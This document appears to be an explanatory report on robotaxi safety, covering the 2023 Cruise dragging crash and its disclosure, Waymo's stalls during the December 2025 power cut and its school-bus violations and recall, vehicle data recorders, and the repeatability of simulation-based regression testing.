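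Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, wants the taxonomy to set a minimum standard for the stop. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* says that a car which pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. The word "minimal" also overstates how much the stop reduces risk. A draft amendment to the UN's technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

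### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

In the Cruise case, pulling over did more harm than staying put would have. Most of the details come from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which reconstructs the events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

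At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody aboard and a human-driven Nissan pulled away side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its front left wheel ran over her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

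The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. One-twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Her body made a wheel slip, the software registered the slip as a fault, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without the fault, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

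According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent blamed three errors: the software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. The software treated the crash as a side impact and moved the car to clear the lane. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman suspects that public anger over robotaxis blocking traffic had pushed designers to make the cars get out of the way quickly. He argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for a human, and should not move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath it.

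Cruise then told some audiences more than others. The next day city officials watched the full video and discussed the dragging. The California DMV says that Cruise did not disclose the dragging at their meeting, which Quinn Emanuel partly blamed on a poor internet connection. NHTSA reportedly received the full video, but its meeting with Cruise did not cover the dragging, and Cruise left it out of both its one-day and ten-day written reports. Journalists saw a video that ended at impact. By the time of these discussions, more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging.

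The DMV received the full video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. On 2 November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and filed its first report to NHTSA that mentioned the dragging. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman thinks the lack of disclosure did more than the crash to shut the service down.

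### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) wrote in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission that the first hours went without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests to the remote assistants rose far above their usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service.

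An example with invented numbers shows how the queue forms. If 20 assistants each need a minute per request, they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, waits stay short. If 30 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars, which is plenty if the cars need help at different times.

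Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, nearly two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), counts these stops as cars when it reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch the car, which is consistent with the city's count of 63.

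By the city's account, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

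Waymo traced the trouble to its confirmation requests, a precaution from its early days. The requests had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) said the company was now adapting them to a larger fleet. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alarm. Waymo can also tell its cars that a whole region is blacked out, so that they send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quoted a Waymo manager who said at a city hearing in March that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in such an outage.

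This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where Waymo once thought one worthwhile. The company's best evidence that the cars can manage without the check is that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its account, Waymo does not say how many of those crossings a human had confirmed.

Waiting for a human would have prevented the woman from being dragged in 2023, but it also left cars standing at junctions in 2025, so the two cases call for different rules. After a collision, a car should stay still until someone has checked around and beneath it. At a dark traffic light, it should not enter the junction until it can get all the way across, and it should wait at the kerb if the human is slow to answer.

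### One car or eight hundred

Stopping usually lowers the risk when a single car has a fault of its own, because traffic flows around it and an assistant is free to help. But when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, they can block the road, ambulances and one another while they all wait for the same assistants.

A safety record that counts the average number of stops per car would not show this difference. If each of 829 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck in any given hour and the causes are unrelated, fewer than one car is stuck at a time on average, and the chance of ten or more being stuck in the same hour is about one in 50 million. If instead one shared cause stops the whole fleet for one hour in every 1,000, each car is stuck just as often, but all 829 are stuck together about every six weeks.

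The cars in a fleet share software, mobile networks and remote staff, so several often stop for the same reason. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) lists several cases from public records. About ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023 and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in severe weather, as designed, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

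Waymo's update deals with dark traffic lights, but the next event that stops many cars at once may have a different cause. The December outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an earthquake could do that on a larger scale, just when the roads have to stay open. Without a connection, extra remote assistants couldn't help, and each car would have to find its own way out of the traffic. Smith noticed that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking others, so someone may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each car as a separate case. Kröger and Brettin warn that a road shoulder may not have enough room for several vehicles, so pulling over may work for one car but fail when fifty try it at once.

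## What the car records and how the records are used

After the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo reported that its cars had made 1,593 long stops and crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Counts like these come from the cars' telemetry.

### What goes into a log

A driverless car logs each step of the driving loop. It records the raw sensor data (camera images, lidar points and radar echoes) and the objects the software detected, each with a position, a speed, a label such as "cyclist" and one or more predicted paths. It also records the path the planner chose and the commands sent to the steering, motor and brakes. Every entry has a time stamp, so an engineer can look up which objects the software had detected when the car began to brake. The log also includes the software version, any faults, and each request to remote assistance and the answer.

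NHTSA expects a company to be able to produce most of this. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, the agency asked for video from 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it. Waymo had to synchronise the video with the car's planned paths, speed and acceleration, and with the paths the car had predicted for other road users. For every incident, NHTSA also asked for the software version, the coordinates and the time of any call for remote assistance, and asked whether the car was inside its ODD.

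Raw sensor data take up too much space to keep in full. If a car records one gigabyte a second, an invented but plausible figure, it produces 36 terabytes in ten hours of driving. A fleet of 3,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, produces 108,000 terabytes a day. The operator therefore sets triggers, such as a hard stop, a fault or a call for assistance. When one fires, the car saves the data from around that moment for upload, and it can later overwrite much of the rest.

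Engineers also have to decide early what the car should measure about its own performance, because the choice affects which sensors, processors and software interfaces they install. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe such decisions in a German research project that continued work on four prototype vehicles from an earlier project. They found it was often unclear who needed which information.

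### Crash recorders

Many ordinary cars already carry an event data recorder (EDR). UN Regulation No. 160 defines it as a device that records a vehicle's motion just before and during a crash. The device stores no sound or video. A typical recorder is triggered when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag fires.

That threshold suits collisions between cars. If a 2,000 kg car at 15 m/s hits a 75 kg pedestrian and the two move on at the same speed, that speed is 2,000 × 15 ÷ 2,075, or about 14.5 m/s. The car slows by only 2 km/h, so the impact alone wouldn't start the recorder. A UN working group is revising the conditions for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. It has also agreed, against opposition from industry, to raise the sampling rate from two samples a second to ten, according to notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.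 At 15 m/s, this means one sample every 1.5 m instead of every 7.5 m.

An EDR cannot show whether a human or the software was driving badly, or why. UN Regulation No. 185, the version of the new global rules for countries that approve vehicles before sale, therefore requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD keeps a time-stamped list of events, such as the driving system switching on or off, an exit from the ODD, or a fallback. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that a collision, a severe fault or a fallback also triggers a detailed recording. It adds that the list can settle who is liable. If the driving system was in control, British law holds the company behind it responsible, not the person in the car.

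| | Operator's log | Event data recorder | Data storage system for automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a detailed recording | Any trigger the operator chooses | A crash above a threshold | A collision, severe fault or fallback |
| What it holds | Sensor data, objects, plans, commands, remote assistance | Speed, braking and similar data; no images | Events with times; near a trigger, vehicle motion, sensor information and images |
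| Who decides the minimum | The operator | Regulators | Regulators |

Amendments from spring 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, require the images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. Seven seconds is enough for most collisions, but the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman in 2023 came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after it hit her. A recording triggered by the impact would have shown the car setting off again with her underneath, but not the end of the dragging, unless the wheel-slip fault had triggered a second recording.

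### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human at the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, used the car's logs in a 2019 report to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

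The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Over the next four seconds the software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched labels several times. With each new label it dropped her earlier positions from its prediction, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

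When the radar picked her up, the car was about 110 m away and travelling at nearly 20 m/s. With the half-second delay and firm braking assumed earlier for a city car, it could have stopped in 50 m. The logs therefore show that the sensors detected her early enough, even in the dark. They also show three separate problems that no eyewitness could have told apart: the unstable labels, the faulty prediction and the deliberate pause. Uber's engineers would have had to fix each in a different part of the software.

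Investigators still needed evidence from other sources about the supervising driver. A cabin camera showed the driver looking down, and a streaming service's records indicated that a television show was playing on the driver's phone.

### What reaches the regulator

An operator shares its logs only in response to a rule or a request. In the United States the main rule is the Standing General Order (SGO), which NHTSA issued in 2021. It requires a company to report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies at first had to report serious crashes within a day and again after ten days. An amendment in June 2025 replaced these two reports with one due within five days. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, and the amendment removed the requirement to report those with no injuries and less than $1,000 in damage.

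On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. When NHTSA opened an investigation, it recorded that Waymo had notified it on the day of the crash and filed the required report on 28 January.

In May the agency asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) presents the shorter requirements as a way to reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information. However, the agency no longer receives reports of some small crashes, which might have pointed to a fault early.

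A recall filing contains much more, including the manufacturer's account of the cause and a dated chronology. But a company usually writes one only after it has decided there is a defect, and by then it may already have sent out the repair.

The UN rules depend even more on data from the road. When countries discussed the draft in March 2026, Japan's representative said it relied more on companies' safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. Manufacturers must keep monitoring performance after deployment and report on it, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. In October the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according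 to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would have been useful in San Francisco in December 2025.

### Signs before a crash

An operator that searches its logs for traffic violations could find a software fault before anyone is hit, instead of learning of it from a crash report. Suppose a fault makes a car break a traffic rule once every 100,000 miles, and one violation in 1,000 ends in a crash. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that mileage, the fault would cause 20 violations a week but only one crash in about 50 weeks, so a search of the logs could find it within days.

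Hard braking is easy to search for but ambiguous. A car may brake hard because its software misclassified steam as a wall, or because a child ran into the road and braking was correct. A search for hard braking also misses cases where the software never detects a cyclist and the car passes too close without braking. Traffic violations are a clearer sign of bad driving, but the search program has to identify when a rule applied.

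The SGO does not require reports of violations that cause no crash. The UN group is discussing whether near misses should also trigger the mandatory recorder, but it hasn't settled what a near miss is or how much recording them would help. The trade associations OICA and CLEPA object to using sudden braking as a trigger in lorries and buses. Their paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), calls it too sensitive for a device that has to store data over several months. The concern about memory is reasonable, since a city bus brakes sharply quite often, but it doesn't apply to an operator with a data centre.

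### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. Other drivers must then stop and wait, often in both directions.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

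Waymo's fleet monitoring picked up the earliest known case, on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and carried on too soon. Police issued no citation. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped at a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. A media report about the Atlanta case led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident reported by the media and none by the manufacturer. NHTSA thought earlier cases were likely, given the fleet's mileage.

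Meanwhile Waymo's engineers were studying why cars were passing school buses more often. They identified the behaviour in October and wrote a software change. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it without waiting for the next regular update. After validation, Waymo sent it to the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

Eight weeks passed between the earliest known case and the update of the last car. That is quick for the car industry, where owners may take months to bring a car in for repair. But the fleet kept driving near schools meanwhile, and Waymo counted 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November for the behaviour the update was meant to fix.

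School districts also kept counts of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Austin's documented 19 cases and Atlanta's six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one case, a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin district told Waymo that the company's software updates were "clearly not working as intended".

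Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools. Waymo said the updates it had completed by 17 November had "meaningfully improved performance", according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). Its Safety Board had decided on the recall three days before the announcement, after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, so the recall recorded the defect but did not change how the cars drove.

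At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. It was the first vehicle to stop. Other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts six vehicles that passed the bus, so the other five had human drivers.

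The car had stopped and waited, and it drove on because a human gave the wrong answer. This was unrelated to the defect in the recall, so the November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented it.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair was good enough, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the software update. The agency has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

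### Did the fix work?

NHTSA's finding is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was on most of the fleet for about nine weeks. The query opened almost a year later, with perhaps 36 school weeks in between. If, hypothetically, there were 40 illegal passes in the nine weeks and 60 in the 36 weeks, 60% would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.7. That pattern would fit an update that removed one cause and left others in place.

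A weekly rate is still crude, because the fleet grew and school calendars vary. The useful figure is the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many of these encounters each car had. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

A short run of encounters without a violation is weak evidence that the software's behavior has changed. If the old software illegally passed a bus once in 1,000 encounters, it would have a 37% chance of completing the next 1,000 without a violation. Its chance of completing 3,000 would be 5%, so it takes about that many clean encounters before it is reasonable to say that something has changed. This assumes that the encounters are similar. A thousand encounters with buses on straight roads in daylight are little help in predicting how the car will respond to a bus at a side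 street, as in Atlanta.

The absence of citations since March is weaker evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a police officer. Waymo's earliest known case did not lead to a citation. But the bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to catch human drivers, and if Austin's other buses have them too, months of term time there without a citation should be some evidence.

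An operator that searches its logs only for the fault it has repaired will tend to conclude that the repair worked. Waymo would have found the 12 January case by searching for any car that passed a bus with its stop arm out, but not by searching only for the old cause, in which cars moved off because the software judged that they were in the way.

### What a log leaves out

Searching for the outcome works only if the software recognised the bus and its stop arm. If it didn't, the list of detected objects contains no stop arm, and the search returns nothing. The raw video may still show the arm, and an operator can later run a larger, slower program over the video to find objects the car missed, but only if the car saved it.

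Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot directly measure how often it misses pedestrians at a crossing, so engineers use substitutes. They can, for example, take into account the light, the weather and the car's speed, or run several neural networks on the same image and measure how much the results differ. Comparing networks does not reveal a missed pedestrian if all of them miss the same one.

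The operator also decides what to save, how long to keep it and, within the law, what to pass on. Waymo uses its own tools to produce the synchronised video that NHTSA requested. If a company fails to answer fully, the agency can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. But NHTSA has to know what to ask about, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports.

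A mandatory recorder takes some of these choices away from the company, but only around the events that trigger it. The three triggers in TRL's account are a collision, a severe fault and a fallback. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases behind its recall, and a car that drives past a bus because its software planned to do so has not suffered a severe fault or gone into a fallback. None of the triggers would therefore have made the recorder save images of the bus.

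## Testing the same behaviour again and again

A log records what one version of the software did on one occasion. To find out whether the car would behave the same way again, or whether a new version would do better, engineers rebuild the situation as a scenario and run it many times. A scenario describes a few seconds of traffic, with parameters the engineers can vary.

### A pedestrian behind a van

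Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario adds ranges. The car might approach at 5 to 15 m/s and the pedestrian might appear 5 to 30 m ahead, in daylight or darkness, on a dry or wet road. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, so engineers can repeat it. The terms come from PEGASUS, a German research project, and Waymo uses them too (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*).

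The test also needs a pass criterion. "No collision" is too strict, because some pedestrians appear too late for anyone to stop. One alternative is to compare the car with a model of an attentive human driver in the same scenario. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and its software brakes half a second after the pedestrian appears, while the model driver takes a full second. Both then brake at 8 m/s², an emergency stop on a dry road. If the pedestrian stays in the way, the car needs about 11 m to stop in time and the model driver needs about 16 m.

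| Pedestrian appears | Car under test | Model driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m ahead | Hits at 10 m/s | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 10 m ahead | Hits at 4.5 m/s | Hits at 10 m/s |
| 15 m ahead | Stops in time | Hits at 4.5 m/s |
| 20 m ahead | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The car passes if it avoids every collision that the model avoids and never hits the pedestrian faster than the model does. Here it passes at all four distances. If an update slowed the software's response to 1.2 seconds, the car would hit the pedestrian at 7.2 m/s in the 15 m test and fail. It would still match the model in the other three tests, so an engineer who had left out the 15 m test would have approved the update.

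Simulation is the cheapest way to run such tests, and the only one in which a collision does no damage. A closed track has real brakes, tyres and sensors, with a soft mannequin as the pedestrian. On public roads, engineers have to wait for a real pedestrian to step out. Waymo combines the three. Its staff act out many scenarios on a track and record the sensor data, and engineers then run new software on the recordings in simulation. They can shift the other road users or speed them up to make a collision more likely. For situations that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those with trams, they also simulate the sensor data.

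The Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which a child ran out from behind an SUV, was close to the van scenario. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the modelled driver would have started braking only about a quarter of a second later than the car.

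By this criterion the car passed. But the comparison starts when the child appears, so it doesn't cover whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there. It was school drop-off time, and NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The car had just let out a passenger in front of the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. Assuming a half-second delay and the same braking, the child would have been about 7 m away when she came into view, and a car going 10 mph could have stopped in half that distance.

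### Replaying recorded drives

Operators can also test new software on drives that their cars have already recorded. Waymo runs new versions on large amounts of old driving data. According to Kusano and colleagues, this uncovers unknown failures and situations that the previous version handled correctly but the new one does not. The company has also used simulation to work out what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes the collisions predicted this way alongside the real ones.

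A replay is realistic only while the new software drives much as the old software did. Suppose the recorded car drove along a street at 10 m/s with another car 15 m behind it. The new software detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes at 5 m/s², stopping after two seconds and 10 m. A real driver behind would have braked too, but the recorded car carries on at 10 m/s and hits the stopped car half a second later. Replay can also make the software look safer than it is. If the new version pulls out in front of a driver who, in the recording, happened to be slowing down for something else, the replay shows no conflict.

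The recorded sensor data also stop matching the car's position once the new software steers differently. If it steers a metre to the left, the simulator has to work out what the cameras would have seen from there, including whatever the van was hiding.

Developers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, but then the result depends on how well the simulated drivers imitate people. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests avoid part of this problem by not counting collisions in which another road user only hits the back of the car, and by not estimating the danger to traffic outside the original conflict. Software that brakes too readily could therefore do well in these tests, so Waymo needs other evidence to detect such software.

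### Old scenarios, new software

In regression testing, engineers rerun old scenarios on every new version of the software to check that it still handles what the previous version handled. The set of scenarios has to stay fixed, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the scenarios rather than the software.

Regression testing is meant to catch problems like the school-bus fault that came with Waymo's August 2025 release. Rerunning old school-bus scenarios could have revealed the fault before the release, but only if the new software judged in at least one of them that the waiting car was blocking the bus.

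A worse score does not always mean worse driving. Kusano and colleagues describe a release that had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in one group of scenarios with crossing pedestrians. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Compared with the model driver, the increase was one collision, and the release still met the criterion, so Waymo made no changes. Braking earlier seems preferable to passing close to a pedestrian. But Waymo's own engineers decided that the extra collisions didn't matter, and an outsider would need the recordings to check.

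### Why identical tests end differently

Regression testing is much easier if one version of the software gives the same result every time, but in simulation it often doesn't. Many driving simulators run on game engines, and in a video game it hardly matters if a crash looks a little different the second time.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A simulator may use random numbers to place background traffic or drop some lidar points. It generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. If an engineer forgets to fix the seed, the traffic changes between runs. Fixing it makes the test repeatable but gives every run the same traffic, so a thorough test uses many seeds and records each one.

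Other causes are harder to control. A physics engine moves everything forward in small time steps, and games often set the length of a step by how long the computer took to draw the last picture, so the steps get longer when the computer is busy. At 10 m/s a car moves 0.5 m in a step of 0.05 seconds and 1 m in a step of 0.1 seconds, which can change whether a glancing contact occurs.

Parallel computing adds variation because processors that share the work may finish in a different order each time, and the order can change the result through rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a tiny difference in a car's position can grow over thousands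 of steps.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how much identical tests vary between runs in CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. They set up six tests at a T-junction and ran each 1,000 times. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, so no driving software was making decisions. The researchers fixed the physics time step and gave the computer extra work, up to about 95% of its capacity. They recorded every position ten times a second, calculated the standard deviation across runs, and took the largest value in each test. They considered a standard deviation of up to 1 cm acceptable.

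| Road users | Collision | Largest deviation | Same, at no more than 75% load and before any collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | No | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars | Yes | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | No | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | Yes | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians | No | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians | Yes | Practically zero | Practically zero |

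Chance and colleagues advise engineers to consider ending a test at the first collision, because the results after it are unreliable. This is a serious limitation when a car's behaviour after a collision matters, as it did in 2023 when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman.

Large deviations can also be rare. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than 10 cm. Someone who ran that test only ten times would have had about a 3% chance of seeing such a deviation, and someone who ran it 100 times about a 26% chance.

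Later studies added driving software. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each for *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. In 96 scenarios (43.6%), the number of collisions or other violations differed between runs. Programmers call such tests flaky. In one motorway scenario, another car cut into the test car's lane. In some runs, the other car pulled ahead first and caused a severe collision that ended the trip. In others, it stayed further back, and the test car recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route.

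In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeat runs began to differ within the first three sets of sensor readings, so the most likely cause was the way CARLA set up the scene. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, gave differing results in only three of 1,000 scenarios. The two simulators ran different driving software and different scenarios, so their results aren't directly comparable, but MetaDrive shows that a simulator can be highly repeatable. In CARLA, collisions with pedestrians varied much less than collisions with vehicles, which is encouraging for the van scenario.

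The driving software was a source of the variation in *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The study reran 658 scenarios that had ended in a collision, nine times each. Only 471 (71.6%) ended in the same collision every time. Apollo's planner always produces the same plan from the same inputs, but those inputs arrive as messages from other modules, each running at its own pace. If a message arrives late, even by a moment, the planner uses an older one. In one scenario, Apollo waited behind another car at a red light in 16 of 20 runs. In the other four, it drew up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit the other car.

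Huai and colleagues reconstructed the planner's inputs from the recorded messages and fed them back to it. The planner produced the same faulty plan every time, for all 658 collisions. This makes repairs much easier, since an engineer can change the planner and check whether it still makes that plan. However, the method tests only the planner and doesn't show how often the unlucky timing occurs.

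*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, meaning that they sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and left them out of its data set. That is reasonable in a study of test selection, but in a safety test it could hide real danger. If the simulator caused the variation, engineers should repair the simulator. If message timing inside the driving software caused it, a car on the road can have the same problem, and four collisions in 20 runs give an estimated crash rate of one in five for that situation. Ten runs would miss a failure with that rate about 11% of the time.

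### Wrong every time

Test results can be repeatable and still be bad. A car that hits the pedestrian in all of 100 runs is perfectly repeatable, but it is much less safe than a less repeatable car that hits the pedestrian in four. The first car's developers, however, will find the fault on the first run and can tell at once whether a repair worked.

Consistent behaviour can make a fault in self-driving cars worse, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day in May 2026.

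A simulator can also be consistently wrong. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, how closely repeated runs agree, from accuracy, how closely they match the real world. If the simulated brakes are too strong, the car stops before reaching the pedestrian in every run, and repeating the test will never reveal the error.

### Thirteen thousand scenarios

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests are among the few large programmes with published numbers. In each test, another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond. Kusano and colleagues report on the tests for Waymo's driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, which then covered streets with speed limits up to 30 mph. There were more than 13,000 concrete scenarios, 48% with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle.

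Waymo compares its car with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The model's response time is based on data from human drivers who were watching the road. It uses whichever of braking, swerving left and swerving right gives the best result, whereas a human would have to choose. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON in the responding role prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. This makes it a demanding benchmark, but Waymo chooses the model's response time and therefore sets the standard its own car must meet.

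Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. Its software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON in each group, in all pedestrian and cyclist scenarios combined, and in all vehicle scenarios combined. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury reaches 10% for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, 5% in a collision between vehicles, or 1.5% for a child pedestrian. The groups prevent good results with cars from making up for bad ones with pedestrians. Within a group, the software can still do worse than NIEON in some scenarios if it does better in enough others.

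The software met the criterion, but Kusano and colleagues don't publish the scores for the 35 groups, so readers can't tell whether it passed narrowly or easily. The results also don't predict a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Estimating that rate requires data from miles driven on the road.

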